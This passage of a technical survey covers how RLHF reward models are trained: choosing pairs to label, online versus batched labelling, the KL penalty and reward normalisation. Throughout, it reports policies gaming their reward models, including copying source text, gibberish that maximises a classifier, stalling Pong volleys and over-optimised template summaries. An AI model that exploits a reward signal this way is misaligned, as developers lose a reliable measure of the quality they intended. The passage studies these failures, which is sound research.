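- the pair that a randomly chosen member scored highest, a method called Thompson sampling;
- the pair on which the members' predictions varied most, as in 2017.

No method did significantly better than random choice. The second method probably fell short because a prediction near 50% often means that people disagree about the pair, so one more noisy answer adds little information. Measuring disagreement between ensemble members was supposed to solve this problem by distinguishing uncertainty caused by too little data from noise in people's answers.

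To find out why it failed, the researchers trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them measure the ensemble's error on every pair. The correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% probability were correct about 70% of the time. They could therefore be used to estimate the overall error rate, but disagreement was a poor guide to which pairs the ensemble got wrong.

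Gleave and Irving attributed the negative result to the pretrained model that all ensemble members shared. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained starting point, but members that all stay close to the same point cannot differ much. Gleave and Irving did not check this explanation by pretraining separate models. Eisenstein and colleagues later showed that separate pretraining does make reward models more diverse, but they did not test whether it improves the choice of which pairs to label. The negative result also concerns only one summarisation dataset, and the software could only choose among existing pairs. A system that generates new pairs might find more informative ones.

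Work on active learning has continued despite this. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) puts an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, so only the small networks have to be retrained as labels arrive. The average of their scores for a response is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. The method subtracts and adds a multiple of the standard deviation to get a lower and an upper estimate. With an average of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a multiplier of 2, the estimates are 0.2 and 1.8. All the networks read the same frozen representation, so their disagreement cannot reflect uncertainty about anything that representation leaves out.

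Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, question whether the most uncertain pairs are the right ones to label. They divide the uncertainty in a pair's estimated score gap by the size of that gap. Suppose the estimated gap lies between 0.5 and 3.5 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.6 for another. Methods that aim to reduce the largest uncertainty would ask about the first pair, even though its first response is almost certainly better and the winner of the second pair is still unknown. With half the width of each range as the uncertainty and the midpoint as the gap, the ratio is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75 for the first pair and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 for the second, so the second takes priority.

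They prove that the number of labels their method needs is close to the minimum possible, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no pair is exactly tied. In experiments on real preference datasets and synthetic data, their methods produced more accurate reward models than earlier active learning methods with the same number of labels.

The 2017 method already did this to some extent, because it measured variance in predicted probabilities instead of scores. If two networks estimate score gaps of 4 and 8 for a pair, they predict almost equal probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997. Estimates of −1 and 1 for another pair are closer together but give probabilities of 0.269 and 0.731, so the 2017 method would have chosen that pair.

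Near-ties can take many labels to resolve, however. Under Zhao and Jun's assumptions, halving the quality gap between two responses roughly quadruples the labels needed to establish which is better. They aim to order every pair correctly, but misordering two responses of almost equal quality does little harm to the policy. A response that the reward model confidently overrates can do far more harm, and a rule that favours near-ties is unlikely to send that response to a labeller.

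## When the labels are collected

A reward model learns from behaviour that the policy soon stops producing. The first labels rate a robot's random movements, or the responses of a language model that has not yet been trained on any reward. As training continues, the policy reaches new situations or writes different responses, and the reward model has to score them even though its training data contains nothing similar.

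Researchers have collected labels on three schedules. In offline labelling, people judge only the starting policy's behaviour and finish before the policy trains. In online labelling, they keep judging the current policy's behaviour while it trains. In batched labelling, people label a large batch, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, and the new policy supplies material for the next batch. The 2017 project and the first text project both used online labelling. OpenAI then switched to batches, mostly because online labelling had made it hard to check the labellers' work.

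### Why old labels mislead

Suppose summaries get better up to a length of 50 tokens and worse after that, and the starting model writes summaries of 20 to 40 tokens. The longer summary in a comparison then usually wins. A reward model that simply favours length predicts these choices well, but a policy trained on it will write 80-token summaries that people dislike.

More labels of the same kind would not correct the error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that if a reward model cannot represent people's judgements exactly, unlimited labels give the best approximation for the responses that labellers saw. A different approximation would usually be best for the responses that the trained policy writes, so even with unlimited training, the policy may miss the behaviour people want most. A more flexible reward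 model could represent the true pattern, but it would still need some labels for long summaries to learn it.

### A falling rate of labels in 2017

For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of the comparisons, 175 out of 700, from a policy with random weights. They then collected labels at a rate proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate halves after 2 million frames and falls to a quarter of its initial value after 6 million. The aim was to have a good reward model from the start but still correct it as the robot reached new situations.

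For Atari, the first 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came from a random policy. The reward model was trained on them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy and never unlearn it. The labelling rate then fell by the same formula, with 5 million in place of 2 million. On this schedule, roughly half of the remaining 5,000 labels arrive in the first fifth of a 50-million-step run.

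The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones had enough influence. By the end of a run, it was no longer training on the first 2,500 labels, including all those of the random policy's behavior.

Human labellers followed these schedules only approximately. The researchers blamed the Hopper robot's irregular progress on one contractor's departure from the schedule. They also suggested that uneven labelling concentrated too many Atari labels on a few kinds of situation, which may partly explain why human labels often produced worse results than labels from a program.

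One ablation collected all the labels at the beginning. The agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This probably happened because an untrained player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips show many lost points and few won, and the reward model learns little about winning points.

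This is strong evidence for labelling during training in control tasks, because the result is averaged over several runs with error-free labels. But a random policy is an extreme starting point, since its behaviour has almost nothing in common with skilled play. A pretrained language model already writes plausible summaries, so labels on its early responses should be more useful for judging later ones.

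### Retraining 19 times during one run

Ziegler and colleagues brought online labelling to text with a more formal schedule. If training starts with N₀ labels and ends with N, the number required before episode n of 2 million is

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

For example, if there are 10,000 labels at the start and 60,000 at the end, the policy needs 47,500 by the halfway point. If the labellers fall behind, training pauses. To make pauses less frequent, the software keeps at least 1,000 requests waiting for the labellers.

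The reward model trains once before the policy starts and 19 more times during the run, each time after the same number of new labels. Because labels arrive fastest early on, about half of the retraining happens in the first 30% of the episodes. Each retraining uses all the labels collected so far, whereas the Atari reward model trained only on recent ones.

To measure the benefit, the researchers trained other policies offline with the same number of labels. Labellers then compared the results on 1,024 texts per task, with three people voting on each.

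| Task | Labels | Preferred online policy | Preferred offline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries instead of the 64% in its table of results, and does not explain the difference.

Online labelling made no clear difference on the style tasks. The researchers suggest this may be because those tasks needed so little data. They also held the style policies at a set distance from the starting model, which may have kept the new text close to what labellers had already judged.

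For summaries, the preference is too large to be explained by chance in which texts the labellers compared, but chance differences between training runs could explain it. Each policy came from a single run, and runs varied a great deal. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred an online policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases. On news, they slightly preferred one trained on 15,000. Differences between runs can therefore be almost as large as the apparent benefit of online labelling.

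The researchers also used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The online policy led by 3.2 points on news but only 0.1 on Reddit, and they warned that the news gap might be "largely noise". They still concluded that summarisation needed online labels for the best results, partly because the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

### Smart copiers and careless checks

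Neither measure shows how much the summarisation policies copied. The researchers called the policies "smart copiers" because they copied selectively. The Reddit policy began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "okay". The untuned model also skipped such openings, so the reward model may have taught the policy only to copy.

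Copying did make the summaries more truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for unsupported statements.

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then trained on human labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on human labels only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

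The untuned model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so labellers who penalised inaccuracy would have rewarded copying. But labellers also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, which a penalty for inaccuracy does not explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers only checked whether a summary was copied, which is much quicker than checking its claims.

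They blamed online labelling for their failure to notice. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, mixed test questions with known answers into the work and removed people who did badly on them. All the test questions used summaries from the starting model, so they looked like the real work at first but became recognisable as the policy changed. A labeller could then take care over the test questions and rush the rest.

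The need for quick answers made this worse. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes long after.

The account is plausible, but the project did not test it. The offline experiments used labels collected under the same demand for speed, so they cannot show whether slower labelling would have prevented the copying. An instruction to penalise copying might have helped under either schedule.

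Online labelling also complicated the engineering. Labelling, reward model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in one stopped the others. To find a fault, the team often had to switch back to offline training. In a style task, one bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text fluent. Labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had ended. They proposed giving every labeller a way to stop a run.

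They planned to label in batches for their next project. A batch can take much longer to collect, which leaves time to check it, and the team can work on the reward model separately. They noted a 2016 finding by Jiwei Li and colleagues that batched and online training performed similarly in a simulated dialogue task.

### Batches in 2020 and 2022

Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan. They returned to the labellers several times and trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, although they described their approach as moving "entirely to the offline setting". Each total below is the sum of the sources they list for that reward model.

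| Round | Total labels | New kinds of summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | Human-written references and the first supervised model |
| 2 | 41,914 | Better supervised models; the best of 8 samples according to an earlier reward model |
| 3 | 47,145 | The best of up to 63 samples; the first policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| 4 | 64,709 | The best of up to 512 samples; three newer reinforcement learning policies |

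Even in the last round, 63% of the comparisons involved only reference summaries and ordinary samples from supervised models. About 23% included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The remaining 14% included a summary chosen by best-of-n sampling, which takes less compute than training a policy.

The researchers had no systematic plan for this mixture and chose what seemed best at the time. The new schedule let them check whether the labellers' standards had changed. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same supervised model and the reference summaries, and the share of labellers preferring each stayed roughly constant.

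The labels improved, but batching may not be the main reason, because the team had also begun to train its labellers closely. The project also doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels, because later reward models had more data, cleaner data and better training settings.

As far as one can tell from its paper, InstructGPT relied even more on early behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that labelling and policy training could alternate continuously, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning. They did not report the exact share or test whether more labels from the later policies would have helped. The reward model therefore had to score a policy whose responses were underrepresented in its training data. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was there to limit this mismatch.

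### Fresh labels in 2025 and 2026

Other developers made repeated batches a regular part of training. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) credits Anthropic's 2022 work on Claude and Meta's 2023 Llama 2 project with showing that several rounds can significantly improve a model. Anthropic's reward models had been unreliable for high-scoring responses, where they had few labels.

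Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the repeated rounds directly. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of people, compared the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels and a 410-million-parameter policy against that new model. Most results are averages of eight runs, which removes much of the uncertainty that affected the 2019 comparison.

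They tried three ways of using the labels: only the newest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or all of them. All three did much better in the fourth round than in the first, especially when the policy had moved far from its starting point. The first-round policy's true score eventually fell below zero, while the later policies' scores stayed above zero. The version that used only the newest labels never had more than 1,000, so its improvement must come from which responses were labelled, not from how many.

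Keeping all the labels worked best, probably in part because that version had more of them, 4,000 by the end. But the mixed sample of 1,000 also did slightly better than the newest 1,000. For text, this favours keeping old labels, as Ziegler did, over the 3,000-label buffer used for Atari. The buffer may still have suited games, where the earliest labels were for random play.

When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it did not recover from over-optimisation even with new labels, and its average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting from the supervised model each round was the most reliable choice, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

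Other researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting more labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes correcting for the difference between the responses labellers saw and those the policy now writes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, which led to faster learning and a higher true reward. Neither approach can replace human judgement when the policy writes kinds of responses that people have never compared.

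*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the strongest recent case for returning to fully online labelling. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 simulated choices and compared offline labelling, batches of 25,600 labels, and an online method that updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. A variant of the online method also chose the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most.

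All the alternatives did much better than offline labelling. The version that chose its pairs needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Fresh labels explain only part of this saving, because that version also chose informative pairs, and the online methods trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline method used random pairs.

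The researchers also had to solve a problem they call tanking, in which online training improves the policy for a while and then ruins it. Their method makes the policy more likely to write a response if the reward model gives that response more than a 50% chance of beating another, and less likely if the chance is below 50%. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented it, but gave worse results.

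Asghari and colleagues project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested, so it is far less certain than the tenfold saving. Their labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they were available immediately and followed the same standards throughout. With human labellers, collecting 20,000 labels in groups of 64 would mean waiting for labels more than 300 times, with little time to check each group before the policy trains on it.

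## The penalty for moving away from the starting language model

The text projects never had enough labels for their latest policies' responses, so they also limited how far a policy could move from the text that labellers had seen. They did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grew as the policy's probabilities moved away from the starting model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

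### Measuring the departure

To calculate the KL divergence, take a response that the policy has written and divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the starting model gives it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the policy's responses:

KL(π, ρ) = average of log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy and ρ is the starting model. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. Suppose the starting model picks each of two responses half the time and the policy picks the first 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

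The divergence from the starting model is larger for longer texts because the differences add up over the tokens. Ziegler and colleagues let their positive-style policy move 10 nats from the starting model. Over a 24-token continuation, the policy typically makes each token it writes about 1.5 times as probable as the starting model does.

The policy trains on the reward model's score r minus the penalty:

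R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and the policy makes a response 1,000 times more probable than the starting model does, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.35. If that response scores 2, the policy receives about 1.65. The policy receives a small bonus for a response that it makes less probable than the starting model does.

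A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Ouyang and colleagues therefore applied the penalty token by token. The reward model's score comes only at the end of the response, but the penalty shows at which tokens the trained model departed from the starting model.

### Why the 2017 agents had no counterpart

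Christiano and colleagues trained agents that started with random behaviour, which was not worth preserving. The only related term they used was an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability across different actions so that the agent keeps exploring.

The KL penalty is closely related to an entropy bonus. One part of the penalty depends on log π and acts as an entropy bonus, and the other depends on log ρ and favours text to which the starting model gives high probability. If the starting model gave every response the same probability, the second part would be constant and only the entropy bonus would remain. The KL penalty therefore keeps a language model close to fluent text, rather than close to uniformly random behaviour as an entropy bonus does for an agent.

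OpenAI took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues. They had used it in 2017 to fine-tune a music generator on rules from music theory, and in 2019 to train a dialogue system on preferences inferred from people's conversations.

### What the penalty is for

In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues treated the penalty as part of the task definition. Labellers judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They also wanted the penalty to preserve variety and keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were valid.

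Stiennon and colleagues give only the last two reasons. Their labellers judged the overall quality of a summary, including its clarity, so the reward model itself could penalise incoherent text. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues mention only over-optimisation.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using the score of the classifier that served as their simulated labeller as the reward. For three unrelated passages from novels, the policy wrote the same string of words, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such text an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

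The researchers then added an entropy bonus without the rest of the penalty. The output varied a little more but was still gibberish, with repeated phrases such as "Love this ride instantly". The policy evidently needed an incentive to produce natural language as well as variety. The experiment is an extreme case, because the classifier was trained on product reviews and had not been trained to recognise nonsense.

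### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that earns the highest average reward after the penalty has a simple form:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

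To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r = β log(π\* / ρ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the modified reward and averaging over the policy's responses gives

average R = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term depends only on the starting model and the scores, so changing the policy does not affect it. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

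Suppose there are two possible responses. The starting model writes the worse one 90% of the time and the better one 10% of the time, and the better one scores 1 point higher. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(1 / β).

| β | Probability of the better response | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
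| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

Only the ratio of the score to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The formula also shows why a slightly weaker penalty can suddenly make the best policy write gibberish. Suppose a meaningless string scores 8 points more than a sensible continuation, but the starting model makes it e²⁰⁰ times less probable. With β at 0.05, the higher score multiplies the string's odds by e¹⁶⁰, so the best policy almost never writes it. The factor reaches e²⁰⁰ when β is 0.04, and at 0.03 it is about e²⁶⁷, so the best policy almost always writes the string.

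Real training runs stop short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward for a 124-million-parameter model by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r / β). After 2 million training episodes, the policy's reward was still clearly below the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. Both the penalty and the length of training therefore limit how far the policy drifts.

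The formula helps to explain why the sign bug in one of Ziegler's style tasks produced fluent explicit text. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty. The penalty therefore still kept the policy close to natural language, but it could not correct the reversed reward, so the policy was optimised for the lowest scores and moved towards ρ(y|x) exp(−r / β).

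### Choosing the strength

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the policy has reached 15, the error is 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double, so a single noisy measurement has little effect.

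| Project and task | Strength | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive style | β adjusted to reach 10 nats | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books |
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive style | β adjusted to reach 6 nats | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | β = 0.03 | GPT-2 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | β = 0.1 | GPT-2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | β = 0.05 | Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
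| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | β = 0.02 | GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations |

The later projects used a fixed coefficient. Their values are not directly comparable, because the reward models' scores had different spreads.

Ouyang and colleagues tested a range of penalty coefficients for InstructGPT and asked people to rate the resulting policies' responses. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Results were poor at 0, where the policy was free to exploit the reward model, and at 2, where it could hardly improve on the starting model. This is good evidence that a moderate penalty helped in their setup, but it does not show whether stopping the unpenalised run earlier would have worked as well.

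Training on the reward model made the policies worse at some standard tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. These declines remained when the researchers tried penalty coefficients of up to 2 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this time penalising departure from the original GPT-3. One likely reason is that the penalty only compares the two models on responses to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts do not use. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the updates did repair the declines.

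### How true quality rises and falls

To measure over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with different penalty strengths against one of their earlier reward models, then had labellers compare the results with human-written reference summaries. Policies that moved slightly away from the starting model improved. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model's predicted preference for the summaries kept rising, but labellers liked them less. Eventually the predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences.

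Samples from a policy about 250 nats from its starting model show what kind of text the reward model scored highly. Over a 48-token summary, that distance means the policy makes each token, on average, roughly 180 times more probable than the starting model does. In one reference summary, a 28-year-old man from San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with an insulting plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent and a girlfriend who keeps talking to her ex follow almost the same template, including the misspelling "thoght". They still convey roughly what each post is about, unlike the gibberish from Ziegler's experiment.

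The problem also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. When the researchers picked the summary with the highest ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap, from up to 2,048 candidates, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

Collecting enough human labels to trace such curves in detail was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

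The results fit simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when the divergence reaches about 20 nats. It falls to 0.79 at 100 nats and returns to the starting model's level at about 148 nats.

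The researchers settled on the formula for best-of-n sampling using data up to the best of 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for the best of 60,000. Choosing the best of n responses moves the policy log n − (n − 1) / n nats from its starting point, so the data reached about 6 nats and the prediction held at about 10.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so policies could optimise further against them before quality fell. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

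Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why optimising a reward model's score may not improve true quality by as much. If the score is the true quality plus independent random error, selecting high scores partly selects errors that happen to raise the score. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. This effect alone can never make quality fall, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy leaving the range of text on which the reward model was trained, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

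### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

In Gao's experiments, policies trained with different values of β had the same gold score at the same divergence, so the penalty did not improve the trade-off between divergence and true quality. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. The researchers therefore set β to zero in all their other runs.

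This seems to conflict with the InstructGPT result, where people gave poor ratings to the policy trained without a penalty. The two results are compatible if that run continued past its peak. Stopping at the peak requires a measure of true quality during training. Gao and colleagues had one in the gold score, but developers working with human labels usually don't. A penalty limits the damage from training past the peak even if nobody notices it.

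Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, which slows the drift from the starting model. With a different setup, Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty combined with conservative ensemble scores prevented over-optimisation with almost no loss of performance.

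Gao's results also show that the same divergence in nats can mean different things for different methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. A policy can change its wording in ways that don't affect quality, which increases the divergence without raising any score. A small, targeted change can also do serious harm.

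Over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy allows a developer to express the score through the policy's own probabilities, as β log(π / ρ) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses:

P(A over B) = σ(β log[π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)])

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train the policy on human comparisons in a single step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined this family of methods, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning had half the fitting error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but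 a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much divergence the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how the right amount of divergence depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, so a policy within K nats of its starting model can improve average quality by at most s × √(2K). This limit is 2 standard deviations for 2 nats and 4 for 8 nats.

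The number of comparisons sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they provide no information about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed s × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The lower of the two limits applies. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further divergence only adds risk. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

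To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they picked the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true quality reached. They repeated the test with the responses weighted by their scores, as in the formula for the best policy.

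With the smallest reward model and error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Quality therefore grows very slowly with more labels of the same kind. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is much weaker with this model than with the larger ones.

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so developers cannot simply convert Aouad and colleagues' rule into a value of β. The theory also assumes that someone chose the pairs before knowing anything about their quality, so it does not cover new labels collected on a policy's outputs as it improves. For that case, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting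 the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final score. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round, but did not test this.

### Training with a weaker penalty or none

Limiting divergence from the starting model is still standard for learned reward models, and Aouad and colleagues describe it as the consensus in 2026. Some recent recipes use a much weaker penalty or none, especially when a program checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems. A correct answer is correct however unusual the text leading to it, so the policy has less need to stay near the responses on which a reward model was trained. If the starting model rarely writes long chains of reasoning, a policy that has to learn them may also need to move far from it. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the developer doesn't have to run a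 copy of the starting model on every response.

The penalty can still help keep text coherent, as it did in the style tasks, when a program checks only the final answer. Such a program does not test whether the reasoning is readable, just as Ziegler's labellers were not asked to judge coherence. Without a penalty, some other part of the training has to keep the text intelligible.

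## Normalising the reward

The coefficient β weighs the policy's distance from the starting model against the reward model's score, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Every project from 2017 to 2022 adjusted the scores before training the policy on them. Shifting adds the same number to every score, while rescaling multiplies every score by the same number. For text with one reward per response, shifting leaves the best policy unchanged, but rescaling changes it unless β is multiplied by the same factor.

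### What comparisons determine

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt x, it cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Two reward models can fit the labels equally well even if one scores every summary of a certain post at about 4 and the other at about −4. Shifting all scores so that they average 0 over a dataset removes one overall constant but not the differences between prompts.

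In control tasks, labellers compare clips from different situations, so their choices leave only one additive constant in the reward undetermined. Adding a constant c to the reward for every frame does not change the predicted choices, because all clips for a task have the same length. In an Atari comparison, for example, it adds 25c to both clips, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. Raising the reward only in frames where the robot is upright would change the predictions, since one clip may have more of those frames than the other.

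The loss determines the scale of the rewards as long as labellers sometimes disagree. If they prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, the average loss is lowest, at 0.582, when A's reward is 1 higher than B's. Doubling that gap would raise the predicted preference for A to 88.1% and the average loss to 0.665.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, provide evidence of both effects. They reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project with three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, and trained each reward model with four random seeds. The table gives the mean and spread of the scores on validation data, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign.

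| Reward model | Mean score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

The mean varied between seeds at least ten times as much as the spread did. Four seeds per size is a small sample, but the pattern is the one expected from the loss.

Labels from an error-free program do not determine the scale of the reward. If one clip is always labelled better than another, a larger gap between their scores always lowers the loss, even with the 10% allowance for random answers, so only regularisation and the length of training limit how large the scores become. Most labels in the Atari experiments came from such a program, so some form of rescaling was more useful there.

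Rescaling human-labelled scores discards information about how strong the preferences are. Suppose labellers are nearly indifferent on one task and have clear preferences on another, giving scores with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. Normalisation sets both standard deviations to 1, so with the same β the policy optimises for the weak preferences as strongly as for the clear ones. Noisy labels also shrink the gaps between fitted scores, which would make the policy optimise for them less strongly, but rescaling removes this effect.

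However, unscaled scores are only approximate log-odds on new data. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models were more accurate on pairs with larger gaps, but that the predicted probabilities did not match the actual accuracy well. They suggested that this was because the validation set contained many kinds of summary missing from the training data.

### The rules from 2017 to 2022

| Project | Mean score | Standard deviation | Reason given |
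|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 0 | 1 | Comparisons do not determine the zero point |
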